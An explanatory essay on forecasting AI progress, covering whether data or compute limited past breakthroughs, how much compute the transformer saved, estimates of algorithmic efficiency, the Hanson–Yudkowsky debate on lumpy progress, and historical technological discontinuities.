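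The hardware part of the 1988 forecast came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about six million dollars, into a machine that exceeded 10 trillion operations a second, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec's explanation was that nobody would give such an expensive machine to AI researchers, and by then he had also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold. Even so, the date when hardware becomes fast enough is at best the earliest date when the AI that runs on it could arrive.

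The best-known statement of the hardware view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years the most effective methods had been general ones that could use ever more computation. In his account, researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helped at first but then held progress back, until a rival approach based on search or learning overtook them with the help of cheaper computing. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, three of which are also in Wissner-Gross's table.

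Deep Blue only partly fits this account because its thousands of hand-tuned chess features were the kind of human knowledge that Sutton considered a distraction. Sutton's argument is also compatible with a shortage of data contributing to the delay. He compares computation with built-in knowledge, and he credits modern speech recognition to more computation "together with learning on huge training sets".

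### How to tell data from compute

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If data limits progress, a new dataset should bring rapid advances even on old machines, and a field without one should stall. If hardware is the main limit, many fields should advance together when computing gets cheaper, even those still using old data. The revival of the 1990s across reading, speech and robotics fits the hardware explanation better, but these fields were also collecting more examples, partly because faster machines could process them.

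An experiment proposed in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) would give a clearer answer. Researchers would train models with the best methods of 2022 and of 2025 on data from each year, using the same amount of compute for all four runs. If the 2022 methods did nearly as well as the 2025 methods on the 2025 data, most of the gain would have come from data. Repeating the runs with ten times the compute would show how much hardware adds, and whether it adds more when the data are better.

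Beren expects data to account for most of the gain in performance. The Chinese model Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Beren attributes almost entirely to having more training data that resembles the tasks people test. Beren bases this judgement on experience and has not run the experiment. If Beren is right, many estimates of algorithmic efficiency are misleading, because forecasters often attribute any gain that compute does not explain to better algorithms.

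Data and compute can also limit a system at the same time. The Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for the original 70-billion-parameter model. Unlimited parameters would reduce the loss only to 1.85 if the amount of text stayed the same, while unlimited text would reduce it to 1.77 if the number of parameters stayed the same. More text helps more in this example, but adding either resource indefinitely cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

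The main constraint on progress can also change, and people in the field may misjudge it. In a quotation in Willison (2024), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalls that in about 2011 progress seemed to depend on better algorithms. He would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times as large, but the use for one was obvious after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Yet by 2011 convolutional networks were already 22 years old and ImageNet was available, and AlexNet combined them a year later.

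### New sources of data since 2012

Wissner-Gross ended by predicting that, with the right training data, existing algorithms and hardware might soon be enough for machines to write long creative works, pass standardised exams or even pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. By 2023 GPT-4 could pass many standardised exams, so the forecast was better than most of its time. But GPT-4 also relied on the transformer, published a year after the essay, and on far more compute than anyone had used in 2016.

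The AI researcher Jack Morris revived the argument in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025). Morris named four breakthroughs behind today's language models and claimed that their underlying methods all existed by the 1990s. The usual training objective goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and an important family of reinforcement learning methods to 1992. What changed each time, for Morris, was the source of data:

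| Breakthrough | Source of data | When the source became available |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Labelled images in ImageNet | About two years earlier |
| Transformer language models, from 2017 | Text from the web | At least ten years earlier |
| Training from human feedback, 2022 | People's ratings of a model's answers | Whenever a developer had paid for them |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, that check answers | Decades earlier |

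The last column, which is not part of Morris's argument, is the main difficulty for it. Only ImageNet was a new resource in the sense of Wissner-Gross's table. The clearest counterexample is web text. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes language models that Google trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, more than the 1.4 trillion that DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. Google's models were tables of *n-grams*, short sequences of words with a count of how often each occurs. They improved translations but could not hold a conversation or write an essay. The text was already available in 2007, but researchers lacked a method that could learn much more from it and the compute to run that method.

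Verifiers also existed long before reinforcement learning worked on language models. Programmers have had compilers since the 1950s, but a model learns from a verifier only if some of its attempts succeed. Beren explains that reinforcement learning began to work once ordinary language models were good enough to earn some reward. Better data had helped them reach that point.

Morris could reply that other researchers would have found another way to use the same data. One group spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network, a state-space model, until it performed about as well as an early transformer trained on the same text. This is good evidence that the transformer was not the only design that could work. But the group already knew what performance to aim for, so its success does not show that anyone would have found an alternative by 2017.

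Morris's argument led to one successful forecast, that researchers would spend 2025 and 2026 looking for everything a verifier could check. AI has since advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where checking is easiest. Morris suggested that the next breakthrough might come from video, about 500 hours of which are uploaded to YouTube every minute, or from recordings from robots.

### What a forecaster should watch

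If the ideas needed for the next breakthrough have already been published, a new algorithm is a poor sign that it is near, and new data or compute is a good one. In Wissner-Gross's table, each breakthrough came between 10 and 25 years after its algorithm appeared, but at most six years after its dataset did. Counts of insights, such as the Median Group's, would have the same weakness as new algorithms, because all the insights could be found many years before any system showed the result.

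However, the table cannot show how likely a new dataset is to lead to a breakthrough, because it leaves out the datasets that led to none. To estimate that, someone would have to list large datasets when they appear and record what happens to all of them.

Morris's version is even harder to use in advance, because Morris dates a source of data from its first use at scale, which is also when the breakthrough happens. Preparations for using a new source, such as spending on robot recordings or on experts who write and grade training examples, would be earlier signs. Beren put the revenue of two data suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each in 2025. Like Dwarkesh Patel, Beren took the need for so much expert work as a sign that models still do not learn as people do, and therefore expected AGI somewhat later.

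A new algorithm deserves more attention when data and compute are plentiful but existing methods make poor use of them. This was true of web text before the transformer and may be true of video now.

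## The transformer: what was new and how much compute it saved

The transformer, which let researchers make better use of web text, began in 2017 as a machine translation system, and most of its parts were only one to three years old. Researchers' estimates of how much compute it saves compared with older designs range from a factor of about 7 to more than 300.

### Where the parts came from

Before 2017 the best translation systems were mostly recurrent networks, such as the LSTM. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a running summary, so it cannot process the tenth token until it has processed the ninth. This makes poor use of graphics processors, which do thousands of calculations at once. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added *attention*, which let a translation network draw on any word of the original sentence. *Attention Is All You Need*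 (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence while keeping attention.

Attention works in four steps. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value.

1. It compares the token's query with every token's key by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. This gives each token a relevance score.
2. It divides the scores by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key.
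3. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%.
4. It adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight.

With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into tables Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V

In *self-attention* the queries, keys and values all come from the same text, so the word "its" can draw information from the noun it refers to. Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata had used self-attention for reading tasks in 2016, within an LSTM. The reference list of the transformer paper dates the main borrowed parts as follows:

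| Part | What it does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | One half of the network reads the original sentence and the other writes the translation | 2014 |
| Attention | Lets the network consult any word directly | 2014 |
| Dropout | Switches off random units during training, which discourages memorisation | 2014 |
| Self-attention | Relates the words of one text to each other | 2016 |
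| Residual connections | Add each layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train | 2016 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range | 2016 |

Vaswani and colleagues added three smaller inventions. The first was dividing the scores by √d_k, which stops large scores from putting nearly all the weight on a single token. The second was *multi-head attention*, which runs eight small attention calculations in parallel so that each can follow a different kind of relationship. They also added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to mark each token's position, because attention by itself ignores word order.

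They then changed one part at a time and measured the effect on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. Using one attention head instead of eight lowered the score by 0.9 points. Replacing the wave pattern with positions that the network learned lowered it by only 0.1. Removing dropout, an older idea, lowered it by 1.2 points, more than either of the other changes.

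These tests did not include the main change, the removal of recurrence, so the evidence for it comes from comparisons with rival systems. On English-to-German translation the results were:

| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single model | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10^19 |
| Best earlier group of models | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10^19 |
| Transformer, base version | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
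| Transformer, big version | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

Even in 2017, the size of the saving depended on the task and the models used for comparison. The base version of the transformer beat the best single model with a sixth of the compute, and the best group of models with 1/23. On English-to-French translation, however, it scored lower than every listed rival. Only the big version beat them all, narrowly outscoring the best group with about 1/50 of the group's compute.

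### Recombination and the cost of testing

The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on this kind of process. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), new ideas come from pairing old ones, much as a plant breeder crosses existing varieties. A stock of n ideas has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 ideas give 45 pairs and 100 ideas give 4,950. If one pair in ten is useful, 10 ideas lead to four or five new ones, while 100 ideas lead to 495. The number of pairs soon grows faster than anyone can examine them. Weitzman concluded that the capacity to test and develop them then limits growth. A laboratory that can test 100 pairs a year will find about ten useful ones, whether 5,000 or 5 million remain untested.

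Testing an idea in AI usually means training a model, so the number of ideas researchers can test depends largely on their compute. The base transformer took 12 hours to train on a machine with eight graphics processors. One such run for each of the 4,950 possible pairs of 100 ideas would have taken that machine almost seven years. The transformer combined at least six older ideas, and there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six ideas from 100, so researchers have to rely on judgement to decide which few combinations to try.

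Studies of patents and papers give the theory some support. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2015), Hyejin Youn and colleagues studied the technology codes that the US patent office assigned to inventions between 1790 and 2010. New codes became rare, but inventors kept producing new combinations of existing codes at a steady rate. Brian Uzzi and colleagues analysed 17.9 million papers in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013). The papers most likely to be highly cited drew mainly on conventional combinations of earlier work, with a few unusual ones added.

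This evidence has a weakness, because almost any invention looks like a combination once it is divided into parts. The theory also predicts that discovery should not slow down for lack of material, but discovery of new algorithms did slow down. Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, traced 128 families of algorithms, each a set of different ways to solve the same problem. In the 1970s researchers founded 25 new families and improved 30% of the existing ones. Both rates fell in later decades, although there were more ideas to combine than ever. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the easy improvements may have run out, or that researchers may have turned to approximate methods, which the data exclude. Counting pairs also misses part of what happened in 2017, because the transformer's most important step was to remove recurrence.

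### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured gains in algorithmic efficiency by retraining well-known image classifiers until they matched AlexNet's performance. Reaching that level took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended the method to text. Few language models reach exactly the same performance, so they fitted a formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and replaced its parameter count N and token count D with "effective" amounts that grow each year:

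N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year in which a model appeared, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of improvement that best fit the data. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so better methods multiply effective compute by e^(a + b) each year. On this estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

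Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives about a 22,000-fold saving in compute, while the physical compute used for training grew about a millionfold. But Ho and colleagues warned that no comparison in their data showed even a 10,000-fold saving. They also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. They estimated that the transformer alone gave a 7.2-fold saving, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, which equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

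The formula assumes that all developers had equally good methods in any given year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower. The formula also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models, but later experiments cast serious doubt on that.

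### Many small improvements and one large one

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold saving by experiment. They trained small transformers and removed one innovation at a time (*ablation*) to see how much more compute each model then needed. Most innovations reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate savings since the LSTM gave a factor of 21.7, but a model that included every innovation saved only a factor of 7.9 because the improvements overlapped.

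Gundlach and colleagues could explain only about a 76-fold saving in compute, even with generous allowances for innovations they had not tested, such as better data. The historical estimate was almost 300 times larger.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and compared how quickly the loss fell as compute increased. It fell faster for transformers. Suppose that the loss above its minimum is aC^(−α) for the LSTM and bC^(−β) for the transformer, where C is compute and β is larger than α. An LSTM then needs this many times as much compute to match a transformer trained with C:

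saving = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1)

If the exponents were equal, the saving would be the same at every scale. With illustrative values of α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, the saving grows as C^0.25, so using ten thousand times as much compute makes the saving ten times larger.

The measured compute saving rose from 7.9-fold at a poor level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extending the lines gives a saving of about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023. The experiments do not show why the slopes differ. One plausible reason is that a recurrent network must pass information between distant words through every word in between, while a transformer connects them directly, and this difference should matter more as models learn subtler relationships.

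A transformer without the refinements that researchers added after 2017 improved with scale at nearly the same rate as a modern one, so those refinements did not change the slope. The switch from Kaplan's scaling advice to Chinchilla's did have an effect that grew with scale, because the two recipes nearly agree for small models and diverge for large ones. Together the changes produce an estimated saving of 3,360 times at 2023 compute levels:

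| Change | Saving | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance of model size and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better data, many minor innovations or an error in the measured slopes could explain the difference.

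The slopes are the least certain part. As Epoch AI points out, the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure depends on extending the lines across about five powers of ten. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs carefully, and better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in each direction, and the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the saving. Their conclusion that a few changes dominate is therefore better supported than the figure of 352.

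### Estimates from 2026

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment close to the one Beren had proposed, though on small models. They trained models with different combinations of publicly available methods and text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 (about 1.5 a year), and six years of better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7 (about 1.2 a year). The two gains were mostly independent, so a newer method did not need newer data to work.

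The oldest method in the comparison was GPT-2, which was already a transformer. The 3.7-fold gain therefore measures only later refinements and, like the ablations, suggests that these saved little compute.

Patel and Han doubt that data matters as much for the largest models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. They also argue that efficiency is the wrong measure for many changes in model design, whose main benefit was to make bigger training runs possible. Some of these changes keep the calculations stable in very large models. Others, such as FlashAttention, save time and memory without reducing the number of calculations, so an estimate in FLOP doesn't include those savings.

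Epoch AI's own guess is much higher, around 10 times a year (80% range: 2 to 50), because it covers all stages of training, including the later ones that produce reasoning models. Epoch AI admits that the evidence is poor. At 10 times a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a million-fold saving in compute, yet the two designs are not very different. Epoch AI thinks better data and savings that grow with scale help explain this, but isn't sure they explain all of it.

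Other estimates measure the cost of running a model rather than training it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a fixed score with openly available models by a factor of 3.22 a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. That is close to common estimates for training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the agreement is a coincidence and that much of the fall in running costs comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

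These estimates may already be out of date for the leading companies. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI published for its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automated research. The losses alone do not separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs.

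### Ideas that look small at first

If a saving grows with compute, an idea can become more valuable after publication. In 2017, the transformer was a better translation system that needed perhaps a sixth of the compute of the best single rival. By 2023, the same idea was far more valuable because developers were using it in much larger models, even though nobody had discovered anything further about it.

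The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of identical transformers with mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, trained with more compute every year. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts always saves a factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies whose results contradict this assumption. One estimates a saving of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20 times at 10^20, and in both the saving increases with compute. The estimates differ widely, but if the saving does grow with compute, an even larger share of progress depends on scale.

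Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development need to know how much of the past gain in efficiency would have occurred without more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to explain the problem. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company would train a model using the 2026 methods and the old budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods could match that model with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, better methods alone raised efficiency 2.5-fold.

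Davidson suspects that the distortion is small in practice, because companies probably compare their methods with those of a few months earlier rather than with the LSTM. That is reasonable for companies' internal figures, but long historical series such as the 22,000-fold estimate are much more susceptible to the distortion.

Compute also affects which ideas researchers notice. An idea that helps only large models will lose to a well-tuned rival in a small test, so a laboratory that screens ideas only in small tests may discard some of the best ones. Forethought argues that such ideas get easier to find as compute budgets grow, since even a crude transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin. Small tests can also lead researchers to overrate an idea. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good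 at large scale."

However, researchers could have seen part of the transformer's importance in 2017. Each of the runs that later revealed the difference in slopes used less compute than the base transformer had, so they could have trained both designs at several small sizes and seen the gap widening, though extending the lines to today's models would have seemed reckless. A forecaster assessing a new design could ask for the same comparison, because the slope shows how performance changes with compute.

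### Algorithms outside machine learning

Computer science has many older examples of gains that depend on scale. The published version of Sherry and Thompson's survey, described in MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, covers 113 families of algorithms and draws on 57 textbooks and more than 1,110 papers. Each family contained eight algorithms on average, of which only a couple improved its efficiency. On large problems, 43% of the families improved at least as fast as hardware under Moore's Law, the doubling of computing power about every two years. In 14% of the families, algorithms improved far faster. These improvements came in large, infrequent steps, unlike the smooth gains in hardware.

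Sorting a list of n items, for example, takes about n² steps with a basic method and about n log₂ n with a better one. The better method is about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and about 50,000 times as fast for a million. In the survey's earlier draft, the median algorithm family improved by 6% a year on problems with a thousand items, 15% with a million and 28% with a billion. Nearly half of the families barely improved, even on large problems.

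Gundlach and colleagues find a similar pattern for language models. For a very small training run of 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20 over the period studied, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's Law would give in ten years. At the scale of leading models, algorithms brought far larger gains than hardware.

The inventor of a sorting method can calculate its advantage for a list of any length, even one longer than anyone has yet. The calculation can be misleading because it ignores fixed overhead. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd's 1990 method for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) needs fewer steps in theory, but its overhead is so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation. They found few such cases among the algorithm families they could check. No comparable calculation exists for a new network design,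 so developers have to train models of several sizes to learn how its advantage changes with compute.

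## Citations, paper counts and sudden jumps

Few people outside the AI companies can afford to train models of several sizes, but anyone can examine research records. Public databases list millions of papers with their authors, topics and citations, and historians have collected performance records for ships, aircraft and explosives. Citations and paper counts show how much attention an idea gets, performance records show what it achieved, and the number of researchers roughly indicates the effort it took. An idea can score high on one of these measures and low on the others.

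### The dispute over uneven progress

Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed since 2008 about how evenly AI advances. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability" that takes weeks or hours and leaves one AI system far ahead of everything else. Hanson also expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but thinks it will be spread across the world. He thinks one team could pull far ahead only if AI progress is unusually *lumpy*, meaning it comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones. Research generally finds that most of the value of innovation comes from small improvements.

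In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) presented DeepMind's Go program as evidence that AI can advance in large steps. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and surpassed human players after three days. Its design was simpler than earlier versions, with one neural network instead of two. As Yudkowsky remembered the debate, Hanson had expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge of each subject and on specialised components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, and it played better than the versions that did. Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

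Hanson replied that one big advance is weak evidence about the usual size of advances, just as one severe earthquake should barely change an estimate of how common such earthquakes are. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. The transformer, also from 2017, is a plausible second case, since it produced most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. But its advantage grew only gradually, and its inventors had published the design for anyone to use. So a very important idea doesn't necessarily put one team far ahead.

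### Hanson's citation test

Yudkowsky had asked Hanson what would change his mind before it was too late to matter, and in March 2018 Hanson proposed a test. He reasoned that bigger advances should attract more citations, so if machine learning progresses in unusually large steps, citations should be distributed more unequally among its papers than among those of other fields. Hanson expected to find little difference, because citations seem to be about as unequal in one field as in another.

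That regularity comes from Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*. They divided each paper's citations, c, by the average for its field and year, c₀:

c_f = c/c₀

By this measure, an aerospace engineering paper with 20 citations (c_f = 3.5) is more successful than a developmental biology paper with 100 (c_f = 2.6). The rescaled citation counts in every field they examined followed nearly the same lognormal curve, meaning that the logarithm of c_f follows a bell curve, with a variance of about 1.3. With that variance, the median paper gets about half the average number of citations, and the top tenth of papers get about 44% of the total. One small computer science category, with 704 papers from 1999, also had a variance of 1.3.

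The curve is less universal than it first appeared. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, studied about 750,000 papers in 184 fields and picked out the 10% with the highest rescaled scores. If all fields followed one curve, about 10% of each field's papers would be in this group. In 55 fields the share was below 9% or above 11%, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the materials science of paper and wood. Differences were smaller when Waltman and colleagues left out uncited papers, and much larger when they counted citations over three years instead of ten. Hanson's test would have to use recent machine learning papers, which have had little time to collect citations, so AI could deviate from the common curve even if its progress were no lumpier than that of other fields.

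Hanson proposed the test but did not carry it out. The nearest equivalent compares years instead of fields. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly citations are spread across 7.2 million computer science papers. The coefficient is 0 if every paper gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if a few papers get nearly all of them. It rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017.

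The rise could reflect unusually large advances or an influx of researchers into one subject. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025. The inequality of keywords in abstracts also rose sharply after 2017, but it had barely changed after AlexNet in 2012, so it did not reflect the start of the deep-learning boom.

Hanson soon added the caveat that citations might depend on the *rank* of an advance within its field instead of its size. Suppose the three best advances in one field are worth 10, 9 and 8 units, and those in another are worth 1,000, 10 and 1. If researchers in both fields cite the best advance 300 times, the second 150 times and the third 100 times, the citation curves are identical, although progress in the second field is far lumpier. Hanson considered this unlikely and suggested patent values as a more direct measure. The caveat deserves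 more weight than Hanson gave it, because a paper can list a breakthrough only once in its references, however heavily the paper relies on it.

Citations can also fall while an idea remains important. Lu and colleagues found that the original transformer paper's share of citations has peaked and declined, as AlexNet's did earlier. But developers still build language models on the transformer. Researchers probably stop citing a design once everyone takes it for granted.

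The entry *Lumpiness* on Issa Rice's wiki raises a different objection. Research is already very uneven in most fields, so one team might pull ahead even if AI research is no more uneven than the rest. Many small insights can also produce a sudden jump if nothing works until the last one is in place. A commenter on Hanson's post gave the first nuclear bomb as an example. None of the many improvements that led to it produced a nuclear explosion by itself, but together they raised the yield from zero to 22 kilotons.

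### Sudden jumps in the history of technology

Performance records avoid the problem of interpreting citations. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group expanded until 2020, covers 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of Atlantic crossings. It measures a jump in years of earlier progress:

jump = (new record − previous record)/(past yearly gain) − years since the previous record

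High-temperature superconductors are a good example of a sudden jump. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record for that temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin (K) a year from 1911 to 1986, when it reached 35 K. Theory had seemed to rule out anything much above 30 K. In 1987 researchers found a ceramic that worked at 93 K. At the earlier rate, that gain of 58 K would have taken 141 years. It took one year, which put the record about 140 years ahead of the trend.

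The result depends on the shape of the earlier trend. If the record had been growing by a constant percentage since 1911, when it stood at 4.2 K, the same discovery would be a jump of only about 34 years. A straight line fits better, giving 16.5 K for 1941 compared with 9.8 K for constant percentage growth, when the actual record was 16 K. Other trends are harder to judge. The *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a trend whose growth rate was rising.

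Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists ten events that caused a *robust* jump of more than a century, meaning one that was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
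| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
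| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Several of these jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed that record-breaking ocean liners reached in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. Aeroplanes kept getting faster while their range was still too short, so by the time one crossed without stopping in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. A forecaster who had tracked the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted this jump. Jumps in AI abilities that depend on several skills may be predictable in the same way.

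Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied (32%) contained a large, robust jump. That share is an upper limit for technology in general, because AI Impacts mostly chose trends that people had suggested as likely examples. In a separate review, the forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that about four (8%) would prove large and robust on closer study, though even 8% might be too high.

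Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of more than ten years. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the previous trend in image recognition, and that trend was based on just two years of contest results. The ratings of chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. This is weaker evidence for Hanson than it seems, because a jump of ten years requires a huge improvement in a fast-moving field. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it would have to grow about a billionfold at once to count as a ten-year jump.

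AI Impacts' data on changes in the rate of progress may be more useful to forecasters. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 discovery, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 K a year, about 14 times as fast as before. The pattern suggests that a jump often marks the start of faster progress, though Grace regards it as a quick observation that needs checking.

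### Topics that surge

Researchers' attention to a topic can also jump. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted the topics of 80,814 papers published at five leading AI conferences from 2017 to 2025. Papers on language models stayed below 340 a year until 2022, then rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Their share of all the papers rose from less than 4% to 19%. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning grew smoothly from 138 papers to 1,202, but mostly because the conferences grew; its share only rose from 5.6% to 6.1%.

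Khanbayov and Kurban then looked for signs that a topic was about to surge. Their early-warning signature has four conditions:

- The topic first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
- It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the past two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

They set the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021, applied them to 223 topics in 2022, and checked which topics had at least tripled their 2022 count by 2025. The signature flagged 71 topics, of which 19 surged (27%). Choosing 71 topics at random would have caught about ten surges, since 13.5% of all topics surged. The signature missed 11 of the 30 surges. One was interpretability, the study of how models work inside, which was too old to count as new.

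The test years were only partly unseen, because Khanbayov and Kurban based their four conditions on five past cases, some of which came from those years. Two of these, language models and diffusion models, surged during the test period, and a third, Gaussian splatting (a technique for representing three-dimensional scenes), did not emerge as a topic until 2024. The definition of a surge is also too loose. The conferences published 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic could triple its paper count while its share of all papers rose by only about a third.

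Surges in papers have also tended to follow changes in what AI can do. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022, but papers on language models increased sharply in 2023. Papers labelled "reasoning" rose from 47 in 2024 to 216 in 2025, after the first reasoning models came out. The signature therefore predicts what researchers will write about better than it predicts what AI will be able to do.

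In the 2025 data, 126 topics met all four conditions, including reasoning, AI agents and *world models*, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. If the past hit rate holds, about 34 of them will surge. The conferences of 2026 to 2028 will be the first test of the method on data that didn't exist when it was designed.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Citations and paper counts do not show how much work an advance took. Economists estimate research productivity by dividing progress by research effort. Lu and colleagues cite a finding that this productivity has halved about every 13 years across the economy. At that rate, a field needs about 5.5% more research effort each year to keep progress steady. AI research effort may well have grown that fast, since the number of AI papers grew about twice as fast in Davidson's data, though papers are only a rough measure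 of effort.

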